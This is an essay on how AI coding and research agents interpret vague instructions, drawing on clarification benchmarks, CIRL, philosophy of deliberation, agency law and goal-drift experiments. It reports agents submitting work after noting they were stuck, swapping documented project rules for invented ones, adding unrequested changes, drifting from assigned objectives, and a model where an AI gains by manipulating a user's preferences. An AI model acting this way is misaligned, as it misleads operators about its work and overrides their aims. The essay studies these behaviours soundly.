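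By default, the agents almost never asked questions. In a separate test, the researchers gave each agent either a full or a short report and said it could ask if anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions about 44% of the short reports. When the prompt stressed that questions were critical to success, that fell to 18%, and the model asked needlessly about only 3% of the full reports. Qwen 3 Coder never asked in this test, whatever the prompt. Good questions also depended on doing some work first. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code and then asked about what they couldn't find there. Claude Sonnet 4 learned nearly as much from about four questions per task as Qwen 3 Coder did from six.

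These models are old now, but newer ones had similar trouble in a harder test. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) has 300 tasks, each with three to five gaps, such as a missing value or conflicting requirements. Most gaps become apparent only after the agent has started work. The agent had a tool for asking a simulated human questions, and had to resolve every gap to pass. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

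| Model | Database queries, full information | Database queries, agent decides when to ask | Software, full information | Software, agent decides when to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 69.1 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 84.7 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 67.3 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 67.3 | 2.0 |

The all-or-nothing scoring makes these results look worse than a count of resolved gaps would. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks and 35% in the software tasks. The GPT models mostly went ahead on wrong assumptions, while Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted its work anyway.

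Training seems to help agents learn when to ask questions and what to ask. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a real gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward based on the share of gaps it found. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks. *CLEAT* (2026) reports a trained agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions in one test set and judged correctly whether to ask in about 84% of all cases.

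*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much agents gain if their instructions tell them to ask questions. Its 100 tasks were based on real jobs from Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, each of which had paid at least $4,000. An agent could question a simulated client without limit, but then had to build the software alone. GPT-6 Astra did best under these conditions, passing 67% of the tasks. The study also tested two other models with no questions and with the complete requirements from the start. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% of tasks with no questions, 49% with questions and 75% with the complete requirements. The figures for GLM-5.3 Flash were 5%, 39% and 71%. For both models, asking questions closed more than half of the gap between the scores with no questions and those with the complete requirements.

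Sometimes asking the user doesn't help, because the user doesn't know what the task requires either. Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks like the payment example, each with five requirements that an agent could discover from the project's code, its records or its behavior when run. The user's first instruction covered at most two of them. Eight leading models met every requirement on the first try far less often with these instructions than with full ones, with drops of 53 to 67 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, fell from 64.1% to 10.9%. Having the agent write a plan first didn't raise the success rate of any of the three models tested this way.

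Liu and colleagues also examined 100 failed attempts, including some by weaker models. In 25 of them, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one it made up, then defended its own rule through later rounds of feedback. The benchmark counts this as a mistake, which is right if the user needs the documented rule, though one could also describe it as the agent setting its own standard.

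All of these experiments show that agents often misread instructions when there is a right reading. They don't show how often there is one, because the researchers designed every task to have one. Trinh and colleagues rejected any gap that lacked a single unambiguous resolution, and Liu and colleagues required the evidence in each project to determine a unique behavior. The simulated users in Ambig-SWE and SWE-Clar had the full requirements, which real operators may not have.

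### Wants that are unfinished or that change

CIRL assumes that the human has a definite *θ* before the robot acts and that nothing the robot does will change it. Liu and colleagues relax a different assumption, that she can tell the robot what it needs to know. The user in the payment example can't mention the double charges in his instruction because he doesn't know about them, but what he wants is definite enough that he would surely object to them if he knew.

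Other instructors seem not to have fully decided what they want, like the mathematicians who worked out their objectives while using AlphaEvolve. Liu and colleagues studied 100 real conversations between users and coding agents and found that 56% of the first instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. An agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later requirements from the project. The other 48% had to come from the user, who may have had them in mind all along or formed them after seeing some work. In the conversations that Li and colleagues analyzed, about 31% of the requirements that clients revealed after their first request came after the first quarter of the conversation. Clients may likewise have had these in mind from the start or formed them along the way.

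If an instructor hasn't fully decided what she wants, a question can help create the answer. Suppose the operator of a codebase has no view about what to improve. If the agent shows her a chart of slow pages and asks whether she would like more speed, she says yes. If it had shown her the list of open bugs, she would have asked for fewer bugs. Either answer is sincere, but it would be a stretch to say that the agent found out what she had wanted all along.

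Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study the case where the AI's actions change what people want. They note that recommender systems and chatbots already operate where users' preferences can change significantly. Their model replaces the fixed *θ* with a *θ*<sub>*t*</sub> that can differ at each time *t*, and the chance of moving to a new one depends on what the AI does:

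*T*(*s*<sub>*t*+1</sub>, *θ*<sub>*t*+1</sub> | *s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *θ*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>).

In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who at first doesn't want them. Showing them the first time scores −100 by his preferences at that point, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later time scores +100. If Bob's preferences at each moment determine the reward, converting him gives a positive total over three or more steps. By his original preferences, converting him would never be worthwhile. The model is deliberately simple and the researchers chose its numbers, so it shows what an AI would have reason to do but isn't evidence of how easily real people change their minds.

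The same problem arises with the codebase. Suppose the agent doesn't ask what the operator wants, but spends the same effort persuading her to want speed, and always succeeds. If her new preferences determine the value of the work, persuasion yields 10 − 1 = 9, the same as asking. If her original preferences determine it, persuasion yields 6 − 1 = 5. The agent therefore has to know which preferences count before it can tell whether persuading her is as good as asking her.

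### How far uncertainty can be extended

A defender of CIRL can reply that the agent should be uncertain about more things. If the operator's wants are not fully formed, *θ* could stand for what she would want after seeing the code and thinking it over. If she has no preference between speed and maintenance, *θ* could give them equal value. If her wants change, the agent could treat them as part of the state of the world and learn how they develop. The operator would still supply the standard, and the agent would still be making predictions about her.

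This reply works well for wants that the operator hasn't stated, has forgotten or would recognize once she knew the facts. It also works for some wants she hasn't fully formed. If she would choose speed after a week with the code, no matter which problems she saw first, the agent can already be right or wrong about that choice.

It is less successful with wants that the agent can influence. Carroll and colleagues point out that adding *θ* to the state leaves open which *θ* should judge the outcome. They compare eight possible answers and find problems with all of them:

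| Objective | Whose preferences count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Can reward making the person easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in views the person would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping the person's preferences improve, and can still reward influence |
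| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, provided the AI doesn't alter how they develop | May leave the AI able to do very little |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Can still reward quick influence, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences singled out as correct | Someone must decide which set is correct |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have, all of which must rate the AI's behavior at least as highly as inaction | May permit only inaction |

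More data about the person would not settle the matter. Carroll and colleagues show that the story in the Bob example can be changed so that the influence seems welcome, while the mathematics stays the same. The AI therefore couldn't determine from the probabilities and rewards whether it had manipulated Bob or educated him.

The operator can settle some of these cases herself. In another example from the same paper, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, but she later orders fast food. A CIRL agent has to treat both requests as evidence about a single, unchanging want, so it can't represent the possibility that she has changed her mind. An agent that allows for change can, and Alice has already told it which request to follow. But she may later want to withdraw that rule, and the agent then needs some further reason to follow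 either her earlier wishes or her later ones.

This reply fails when there is no fact about what the operator wants for the agent to predict. Suppose she would choose speed if she saw the slow pages first and fewer defects if she saw the bugs first. She would be content either way and has no view about which order is better. The probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would then describe, at most, what she is likely to end up wanting rather than what she already wants, and that depends partly on what the agent decides to show her.

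## Interpretation as making a vague aim definite

An operator can tell an agent to improve her codebase without having a settled view of what would improve it. The agent then has to decide what "improved" will mean, so it seems to set part of the objective itself.

Design projects often begin with a vague aim. *Specificationism* (Millgram, 2008) discusses Aramis, a transport system in which French government bodies and the contractor Matra Transport invested about half a billion francs during the 1970s and 1980s. A passenger would sit down, enter a destination and ride there without changing or stopping. Many commuters would like that, but an engineer who heard only this description wouldn't know what to build. Before any supplier could bid on a part, someone had to finish deciding what Aramis was.

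A defender of the estimation model could reply that the operator values speed and fewer defects equally, so the agent can estimate her wants correctly and pick either one. But the two values could instead be incommensurable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* entry defines two values as incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good.

Philosophers usually tell the two situations apart by adding a small bonus. Let *S* be a faster codebase and *D* one with fewer defects, and suppose the operator has no preference between them. Now offer her *S*⁺, which is *S* plus a free week of server time. If she valued *S* and *D* equally, she would now choose *S*⁺ over *D*. Suppose she still has no preference. If a function *u* gave a higher number to whatever she prefers and equal numbers where she has no preference, then

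*u*(*S*) = *u*(*D*) and *u*(*S*⁺) > *u*(*S*), so *u*(*S*⁺) > *u*(*D*).

That would mean she prefers *S*⁺ to *D*, which she doesn't. No such function exists, so no value of *θ* describes her. She might have a preference she hasn't discovered yet, which would look much the same from the outside. But if she has none, better estimation won't help the agent.

### Means and parts of an end

One traditional view implies that the agent is still not deciding about the objective. Aristotle wrote in *Nicomachean Ethics*, "We deliberate not about ends but about means." A doctor doesn't deliberate about whether to heal, or an orator about whether to persuade. Each assumes the end and considers how to reach it. Similarly, the agent would take improvement for granted and decide only about means.

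Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, points out that Aristotle's expression for "means", more literally "what is toward the end", has two senses. It can refer to something that causes a separate result, as a drug relieves pain or a cloak keeps out the cold. It can also refer to a *constituent* of the end, something whose existence counts as achieving the end in whole or in part. *Why Prefer a System of Desires* quotes Bernard Williams's example of looking for a constituent, in which a person who wants entertainment decides what would make for an entertaining evening. If she goes to a comedy, the comedy is the entertaining evening rather than a cause of it.

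Experiments can settle many questions about causes. An agent can add a cache (a store of recent results) to a program and measure whether pages load faster. But it can't measure whether faster pages would improve the codebase more than fewer defects would, because it first needs to know how much each counts as an improvement. Some things both cause improvement and are part of it. A good set of tests helps programmers catch errors, and many programmers would say that having one is part of a codebase being in good condition.

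According to Wiggins, Aristotle regarded specifying the end as partly an intellectual problem, which a person can get wrong. A self-indulgent man's choices, for example, reveal his misconceptions about what is worth pursuing. Crifasi (1998) replies to Wiggins in *Are Ends Subject to Deliberation in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, defending a reading in which there is a single highest end and practical wisdom is still vital for fitting action to circumstances. The distinction between causes and constituents is useful whoever is right about Aristotle.

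Aurel Kolnai went further in *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962). *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* attributes to him the view that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. One reason to think so is that once someone has completely fixed an end, which action would achieve it is a factual question. But the view implies that a courier planning the quickest route isn't reasoning practically, which is hard to believe. The argument about open-ended instructions needs only the weaker claim that some deliberation is about ends.

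Henry Richardson has given the most detailed account of how such deliberation works. Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, defines specification as a relation between two ends or norms, and distinguishes it both from deducing a conclusion from a rule and from finding means to an end. His earlier article *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems* (1990) gives conditions for it. Roughly, an aim *p* specifies an aim *q* if:

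- anything that satisfied *p* would also satisfy *q*, and
- *p* adds details to *q*, such as what to do, when, how or for whom, and these details are relevant to *q*.

"Improve this codebase by making the checkout page load twice as fast before the November sale" specifies "improve this codebase", provided nothing else gets worse. "Turn this codebase into a chess game" doesn't, because a chess game wouldn't be an improved version of the shop's software. "Improve this codebase on a Tuesday" normally fails because the day is irrelevant. But "improve this codebase by fixing the 40 oldest bugs" meets the conditions just as well as the checkout version, so the conditions exclude some readings but still leave the agent with many.

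Richardson's 1986 dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, defends choosing a specification according to "fit". In a holistic account of this kind, a person looks for the version of an aim that her other commitments best support, and she may adjust those commitments too. When an agent specifies someone else's aim, it matters whose commitments the result has to fit. If the agent chooses the checkout page because the operator's company earns most of its money in the November sale, the operator's other aims determine the choice, even if she never considered the question. If the agent instead splits up the largest files because its training made it prefer short ones, it has fitted her aim to its own preferences.

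Delegating this work is also somewhat odd. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* entry, people often want things like career success or loyalty to their friends without being clear about what these require. They have to specify such aims before they can look for means to them, and there are no straightforward criteria for specifying them successfully. The entry adds that working out what success means to you also helps you get clear about the values that define who you are. If that's right, a person who lets someone else decide what counts as her success is delegating part of the work of clarifying her own values, as well as a technical problem. Codebases are less personal, but the operator of a research project may care about the project in much the same way.

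### "Do good research"

Suppose the director of a sleep charity gives an agent a budget and tells it to "do good research on insomnia". The agent considers repeating a well-known experiment with ten times as many participants, developing a new theory of why some treatments work, or combining existing sleep records into a free database.

Some of the agent's decisions are about causal means, such as how to recruit participants and which statistical software to use. Evidence can show that one way of recruiting is cheaper than another. Reliability, originality and usefulness, however, are part of what good research is. The agent could learn everything about insomnia and still not know whether a reliable replication is better research than an original theory.

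The word "good" still rules out a lot. Inventing data or drawing a general conclusion from four patients would be bad research whatever the agent thought. Researchers share these standards, and the director relies on them without mentioning them. Her charity's circumstances may rule out more. If it has promised its donors a public database, an agent that overlooks the promise and writes a theory has misunderstood its job. But if nothing in the charity's plans or the director's views favors any of the three projects, the agent's choice determines which kind of good research the charity pays for.

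The agent could also try a little of each project. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on moral reasoning discusses John Stuart Mill's "experiments in living", in which people try something and see whether it works. This goes beyond ordinary learning about causes only if they stay open about what "working" means. In Mill's case, they can learn from experience what some of the "parts" of happiness are. Suppose the agent runs a small version of each project and finds that doctors ignore the theory but consult the database every day. So far it has learned only about causes. If it then concludes that everyday usefulness matters more than originality, it has gone further, to a conclusion that the doctors' behavior supports but doesn't prove. The director could draw that conclusion herself after reading the results. If the agent draws it alone and spends the rest of the budget accordingly, it has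 revised its idea of good research without consulting her.

### Weak and strong discretion

An agent that has to use judgment isn't necessarily free to choose. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew this distinction in *The Model of Rules* (1967), while discussing whether judges make new law when existing rules don't settle a case. He compared discretion to the hole in a doughnut, which exists only because of the ring around it.

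In Dworkin's example, a lieutenant orders a sergeant to take his five most experienced men on patrol. It may be hard to tell who they are, so the sergeant has to use judgment to apply the lieutenant's standard. Dworkin calls this *weak discretion*. If the lieutenant instead tells him to take any five men, the sergeant has *strong discretion*, because the lieutenant has set no standard for choosing them.

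Dworkin also described another weak sense of discretion, in which an official's decision is final. A baseball umpire decides whether the runner or the ball reached second base first, and no other official can reverse the call, but the call can still be wrong. Similarly, if the sergeant took five recruits, he disobeyed the order, even if his radio failed and the lieutenant never heard whom he took. A decision can be mistaken under the standard even when nobody has the authority to overrule it. An agent that works unsupervised overnight can therefore misread its instructions, even if the operator never looks at the result.

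Dworkin noted that a sergeant with strong discretion can still be criticized for choosing stupidly, maliciously or carelessly. But nobody can fairly say that he disobeyed the order by picking the wrong five men.

A single instruction can give both weak and strong discretion. Suppose one soldier has served nine years but has been on three patrols, while another has served four years and been on sixty. The lieutenant is planning a patrol, so the sergeant should probably count patrols. If two men tie for fifth place on every measure that could matter, the sergeant may take either. He has weak discretion in ranking the men and strong discretion in breaking the tie. Open-ended instructions to AI agents often give both kinds of discretion too.

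| Instruction | Where discretion is weak | Where it is strong | A clear mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Improve this codebase", from an operator who would choose speed however she considered the matter | Which improvement to make | Equally good ways of making the code faster | Tidying files while pages stay slow |
| "Improve this codebase", from an operator with no view about speed or defects | What counts as an improvement at all | Whether to work on speed or defects | Making the software slower and less reliable |
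| "Do good research on insomnia" | Honesty, rigor and fit with the charity's plans | The kind of project, if nothing in those plans favors one | Inventing data |
| "Write about any subject you like" | Producing a piece of writing | The subject | Delivering a spreadsheet |

The two instructions to improve the codebase use the same words, so we can't tell from the wording alone which kind of discretion an agent has. That also depends on the operator's other aims and what she would conclude on reflection.

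An agent with strong discretion decides part of the end only when its discretion is over a constituent of that end, as when it chooses between speed and fewer defects for an operator who has no view. The sergeant who picks any five men chooses only who will carry out the lieutenant's patrol. Likewise, an agent that picks between two equally good software libraries chooses only how to get the result.

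Dworkin used his distinction to argue that judges have only weak discretion in difficult cases, because legal principles still bind them when no rule settles the case. One could similarly argue that the principles of good engineering always determine what the agent should do. This is harder to believe than Dworkin's claim. A judge has statutes, earlier decisions and centuries of argument to work with, whereas the agent may have only a short message and a folder of code. Engineers also accept many different codebases as good.

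### How law and economics treat gaps

People have long delegated vague jobs to each other, and the law has rules for what the delegate may do. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) is an influential summary of these rules in the United States. Under section 2.02, an agent has authority to do what the principal's words or conduct indicate, along with whatever is necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives. The agent's reasonable understanding when deciding how to act determines the scope of this authority.

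Suppose a shop owner tells her manager to "get the shop ready for winter" and goes abroad. She says nothing about heaters, but the manager knows that the old ones broke in March and buys new ones. Section 2.02 works roughly as follows:

1. If the manager knows what the owner meant by her words, that meaning governs, even if a stranger would have understood them differently.
2. If he doesn't know, he must interpret them as a reasonable person in his position would, given the context, what he has notice of, and his duty of loyalty to her.
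3. His understanding of her objectives must likewise fit what she has conveyed and what a reasonable person would infer from the circumstances in which she gave him the job.

The manager may supply most of the plan, but nobody would say the shop's objectives have become his. The rules also let him rely on what a reasonable manager would infer when the owner has no opinion about heaters. His duty of loyalty means he can't fill the gap to suit himself, for example by buying the heaters from his brother at twice the usual price.

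The law treats the matter this way because courts need to know whether the owner has to pay the supplier when the manager orders heaters on her behalf. They can answer that without deciding who thought of heaters, or whether the owner had any wish about them before she left. Section 2.02 therefore shows that a delegate can fill gaps while serving someone else, but not that the delegate never decides anything about the aim.

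Economists study similar gaps in contracts. A complete contract would state what each party must do in every situation. Nobody can write one for most jobs, because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes time, and courts can't verify some of what matters. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compare the reward that designers give an AI system to an incomplete contract. They describe a robot that is rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot has no reason to avoid it. A human worker on the same terms would walk around the vase, because courts, customs and common sense fill in what the contract leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will also need some way to draw on these shared norms and institutions.

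Another part of contract theory deals with who has the right to decide what a contract leaves open. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart defined owning an asset as having these *residual rights of control* over it. If a contract between a printer and a publisher doesn't cover running the presses on Sundays, whoever owns the presses decides. An operator usually keeps a similar right over her codebase. The agent decides what her instructions leave open because she hasn't used that right, and she can still use it later.

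### Agents without the shared background

These rules assume that the delegate knows how people normally do things. Language-model agents have much of this knowledge from training on enormous amounts of human writing. The robot in the 2018 example had only its reward to guide it, whereas a current language model can explain why nobody should knock over a vase.

Lack of local knowledge is a bigger problem. The shop manager remembers the broken heaters and the owner's complaints about last year's bills. An agent that starts with a folder of code may not know that the team tried the same redesign two years ago and hated it. Even when the project records what the agent needs, the agent may substitute a rule of its own, as Liu and colleagues found in a quarter of the failed attempts they examined.

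Human delegates also have reasons to care about the customs that fill gaps in their instructions. A manager who abuses his position can lose his job, his reputation or a lawsuit, while an AI agent doesn't face these consequences in the same way. Designers can train it to respect the operator's interests, but then the operator's protection depends on that training. The *Restatement*'s commentary describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents, so section 2.02 applies to AI agents only by analogy.

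Scale matters too. One manager's taste in heaters affects one shop, but a single model may fill the same gap in the same way for thousands of operators. Suppose none of them has a view on speed versus defects, and the model nearly always chooses speed. Each operator may be content, but the model's tendency will have shaped a large amount of software in a way no operator chose.

These differences make AI agents less reliable at filling gaps, but they don't make the objective the agent's own. A new employee from another country may not know that "by the end of the week" means Friday at noon in his office. If he delivers on Friday evening, he has misunderstood the deadline and missed it, but he hasn't set a deadline of his own. Operators can likewise judge an agent by what a competent person with the same information would have understood, even if the agent often falls short of that.

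### Whether any instruction fixes its own application

More detailed instructions would reduce the gaps but might never remove them. Many writers in medical ethics have adopted specification as a way to apply abstract principles. *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* argues that nobody can fully spell out how moral properties relate to nonmoral ones. If "good research" is similar, no list of measurable features will capture it completely, and applying the list will always take some judgment.

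A more extreme argument holds that no instruction determines how it should be applied. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who learns to continue a series by adding 2. The pupil does well up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, he insists that he is going on in the same way. He may have understood "add 2" as we would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, and so on". His earlier answers fit both rules. Wittgenstein described the resulting paradox, that a rule can't determine any action because any action can fit the rule under some interpretation.

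Saul Kripke developed this into a skeptical argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He defined an operation called "quus":

*x* ⊕ *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A skeptic says that she has always meant quus by "plus", so she should have answered 5. All her past sums fit both operations. She could reply that she learned to add by counting, but the skeptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. She could also say that she is disposed to answer 125. But people are also disposed to make some mistakes, so what she would answer doesn't establish what she should answer.

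If this argument works for "improve this codebase", it works equally for "take your five most experienced men" and for the evaluation function *h* that an AlphaEvolve user writes. Running *h* on a computer doesn't avoid the problem, since computers can malfunction, and the skeptic will ask what makes one output correct and another a malfunction. Everyone who follows any instruction would then be supplying its meaning, so the argument can't show that open-ended instructions are special.

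The usual responses to the paradox restore the difference between the ordinary gaps in an open-ended instruction and the gap that Kripke's skeptic finds everywhere. Wittgenstein held that we can grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that we show this grasp in what we call following the rule in actual cases. On Kripke's reading, we are entitled to say that someone means addition if her answers agree with those of the people around her. Nearly everyone who can add agrees that 68 + 57 is 125, so a person who answers 5 has made a mistake. Competent programmers also agree that deleting a shop's payment system wouldn't improve it, but they disagree about whether a week is better spent improving speed or fixing defects. Agreement can't be the whole standard, since an operator may use a word in her own way and the agent may know it, but it does separate the two kinds of gap.

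### A test for readings

An agent is interpreting someone else's objective, however much detail it adds, if its reading of the instruction could be wrong by some standard outside the agent. That standard might come from what the operator already wants, what she would conclude on reflection, her other aims, or the shared norms of the work. Where there is no such standard, the agent is choosing that part of the objective itself.

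The test works best on one decision at a time. Suppose the agent whose operator has no view about speed or defects makes the pages faster by removing the login system. It is mistaken to interpret her instruction as allowing this, because locking customers out conflicts with her evident aim of running a shop. But nothing outside the agent counts against putting speed ahead of fixing bugs, so that interpretation isn't mistaken. The agent chose that part of the aim itself, even though it did the work for her benefit and she can still cancel it.

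Suppose she looks at the faster pages and says she would rather have had fewer defects. She could be *correcting* the agent by pointing to something she wanted all along, or to an aim it should have taken into account. She could also be *revising* the objective because seeing the result gave her a new preference. A correction shows that the agent misread her, but a revision is a new instruction and doesn't count against the agent's earlier reading. The two can be hard to tell apart, even for her, because people don't always remember what they wanted before they saw the result.

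A standard can also exist even if no one can consult it. The operator may have had a definite wish but died before explaining it. The agent's reading of the instruction could then be wrong even if the agent never finds out, just as the umpire's final call could be wrong.

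## Choosing subgoals

An agent that has worked out what "improve this codebase" means still has to decide how to do it. Suppose it has good evidence that the operator wants a faster checkout page. She never mentioned profilers, caches or databases, so the agent has to choose the subgoals itself. If that were enough to make its objective self-chosen, nearly every agent with a multi-step task would be choosing its own objectives.

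### How an agent breaks a job into parts

A language-model agent often plans in writing. The model writes down a few aims that would together complete the job, picks one, and breaks it down further until it reaches something it can do with a single tool call. For the checkout page, the plan might be:

- Make the checkout page load faster.
  - Find out where the time goes.
    - Run a profiler, which measures how long each function takes.
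  - Speed up the slowest part.
    - Store the result of a tax calculation that the page keeps repeating.
    - Run the tests again.

The agent doesn't have to finish the plan before it starts. If the profiler shows that most of the time goes on database queries, the agent can drop the tax calculation from the plan and add subgoals for the database. Each subgoal serves the goal above it, and only the top goal is based directly on the instruction. A subgoal several levels down may therefore surprise the operator, even if every step that led to it was sensible.

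In many agents, the plan is just text in the *context*, the record of instructions, actions and results that the model reads before each action. An aim can keep influencing the agent after the reason for it no longer applies, because the aim is still in the record.

### Closed and open delegation

Operators can leave more or less of this planning to the agent. Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone argued in *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (1998) that an account of autonomy should rest on the different kinds and levels of delegation. In their work, a delegated task is a pair

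*τ* = (*α*, *g*),

where *α* is an action or plan and *g* is the result it should bring about. In *closed delegation*, the client specifies *α* and the other agent only carries it out. In *open delegation*, the client specifies *g* and the other agent finds a suitable *α*. Many instructions fall somewhere in between.

"Run the profiler on the checkout code and save the output" is nearly closed. The agent still has to find the command that starts the profiler, but few people would call that planning. "Make the checkout page load in under a second" is open. The operator may delegate this way because she doesn't know why the page is slow, and the agent will know more once it has looked at the code. She has still specified the result, which anyone can check by timing the page.

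Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes open delegation on a larger scale. Researchers gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. Over 800 cumulative hours, they closed 97% of the gap between the worst expected performance (the weak supervisor alone) and the best (the strong model trained on correct answers). Two human researchers closed about 23% in roughly a week. The agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, so *α* came almost entirely from the agents and *g* from the researchers.

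"Improve this codebase" is more open than either example because it also leaves part of *g* unsettled. An agent that adopts a subgoal under such an instruction may be planning how to reach the result, deciding what the result is, or doing something else.

### Means, specifications and additions

Consider three aims that an agent might adopt after reading the instruction:

- It decides to profile a slow function so that it can make the function faster. This is a *means*, an aim the agent adopts because it should help bring the objective about.
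- It decides that the codebase will count as improved when the tests exercise 90% of its lines, a measure called test coverage. This is a *specification*, which settles part of what the objective is.
- It decides to replace the login system because it looks dated. This is an *addition*, an aim that neither helps to bring the objective about nor spells it out.

Profiling a function is a waste of time if the function turns out to take a thousandth of a second. A test coverage target is wrong if it doesn't reflect what the operator wants or what good engineering requires. An agent could add a secure new login system that never fails, and the operator could still fairly ask why the agent was working on it.

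The same action can belong under any of these headings, depending on why the agent does it. Replacing the login system would be a means if the old one was delaying the checkout page. It would be part of a specification if the agent had concluded that this operator considers up-to-date components an improvement. A list of the agent's changes is therefore not enough to identify which aims it added. Its explanations may not be enough either, since almost any change a programmer might like can be described as a way to "improve" the software. Added aims are much easier to spot under a specific instruction such as "fix the export button".

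Many additions are attempts to help. In *Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor*, Falcone and Castelfranchi (2000) distinguish four ways a contractor's help can differ from what the client delegated: sub help, over help, critical help and hyper-critical help. Roughly, a contractor gives sub help by doing less than the client asked, and over help by doing what the client asked and more. Critical help achieves the result by changing the requested plan, while hyper-critical help sets the request aside to serve another of the client's interests. In *Levels of delegation and levels of adoption*, they describe conflicts as collaborative when they arise because a contractor wants to help the client "better and more deeply".

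An agent that fixes the checkout page and then replaces the login system for the operator's benefit is giving "over help", meaning more help than was requested. The agent chose the extra aim itself, but chose it to serve the operator. If the agent replaces the login system only because its training gave it a preference for newer software, the aim serves the agent's own preference instead. The unrequested change looks the same in both cases.

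### The dependence test

We can try to separate the two agents by asking what would make each of them stop. According to the *dependence test*, a subgoal is derived from the assigned objective if the agent would drop it once it stopped serving that objective. This applies Castelfranchi's idea of a relative goal, which an agent holds only while it has a certain belief. If *O* is the assigned objective and *s* is a subgoal, agent *x* holds *s* as a derived subgoal when

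R-Goal(*x*, *s*, Bel(*x*, Serves(*s*, *O*))).

Whether a subgoal is derived depends on the agent's belief, which can be wrong. An agent that thinks a cache is still speeding up the page will keep maintaining the cache after it has stopped working, and maintaining it is still a derived subgoal.

An evaluator can apply the test by giving the agent information that means the subgoal no longer serves the objective, then observing what the agent does. In the slow function example, the agent could learn that a colleague has already measured the function and posted the results, so it no longer has a reason to profile it.

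The 90% coverage target is harder to test because the agent now treats coverage as improvement itself, so no measurement of the code could show it that coverage has stopped leading to improvement. The test has to change the agent's evidence about what the operator wants instead. She might say that she doesn't care about coverage, or the agent might find a note that the team will delete half the code next month. If the agent then drops the target, its specification depended on her aims. If it keeps writing tests and insists that a well-tested codebase is a better one, it has replaced her objective with its own version.

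While replacing the login system, the agent might learn that the old one works, customers like it, and the operator only wants a faster checkout page. If the agent then stops, it had misjudged what she wanted, but if it continues, its aim doesn't depend on hers.

The test gives an awkward result when an agent has two reasons for the same subgoal. Suppose an agent splits up a large file because the operator wants code that is easier to maintain, and also because it has a trained preference for short files. It would keep splitting files even if she no longer wanted maintainable code, so the subgoal isn't derived, although until then it fully served her purpose. Employees who enjoy their work also have two reasons for doing it. The test can show that an agent has a reason for an aim besides the assigned objective, but that doesn't mean the aim conflicts with the objective.

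An agent might also carry on with a subgoal without having any other reason to. Someone who starts a new job and absent-mindedly drives to her old office hasn't made getting there one of her goals, since she would turn around as soon as she noticed. This matters for interpreting experiments, which record what agents do but often can't establish why.

### When a means becomes an end

*Goal drift* is an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned objective over time. In one form, *intrinsification*, the agent adopts a means to its objective as a permanent objective. For instance, a company might start out making money to fund medical research and end up making money for its own sake.

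In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues ran an experiment close to the dependence test. Language-model agents managed a simulated investment fund, and their objective was to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. The researchers instructed each agent to maximize profits first, as an intermediate step, until the fund met a condition such as holding more than $5 billion in assets. The agent then had to notice that the condition had been met, sell the high-emission stocks and return to its original objective. The profit phase lasted between 2 and 64 simulated quarters, and the researchers observed the 10 quarters that followed.

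Two scores measured drift, each with a maximum of 1. The first compared the share of the available budget that the agent put into low-emission stocks with the share in a baseline run that had no profit phase. If the baseline agent invested 80% this way and the tested agent 60%, the score was 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The second was the excess share of high-emission stocks that the agent still held at the end.

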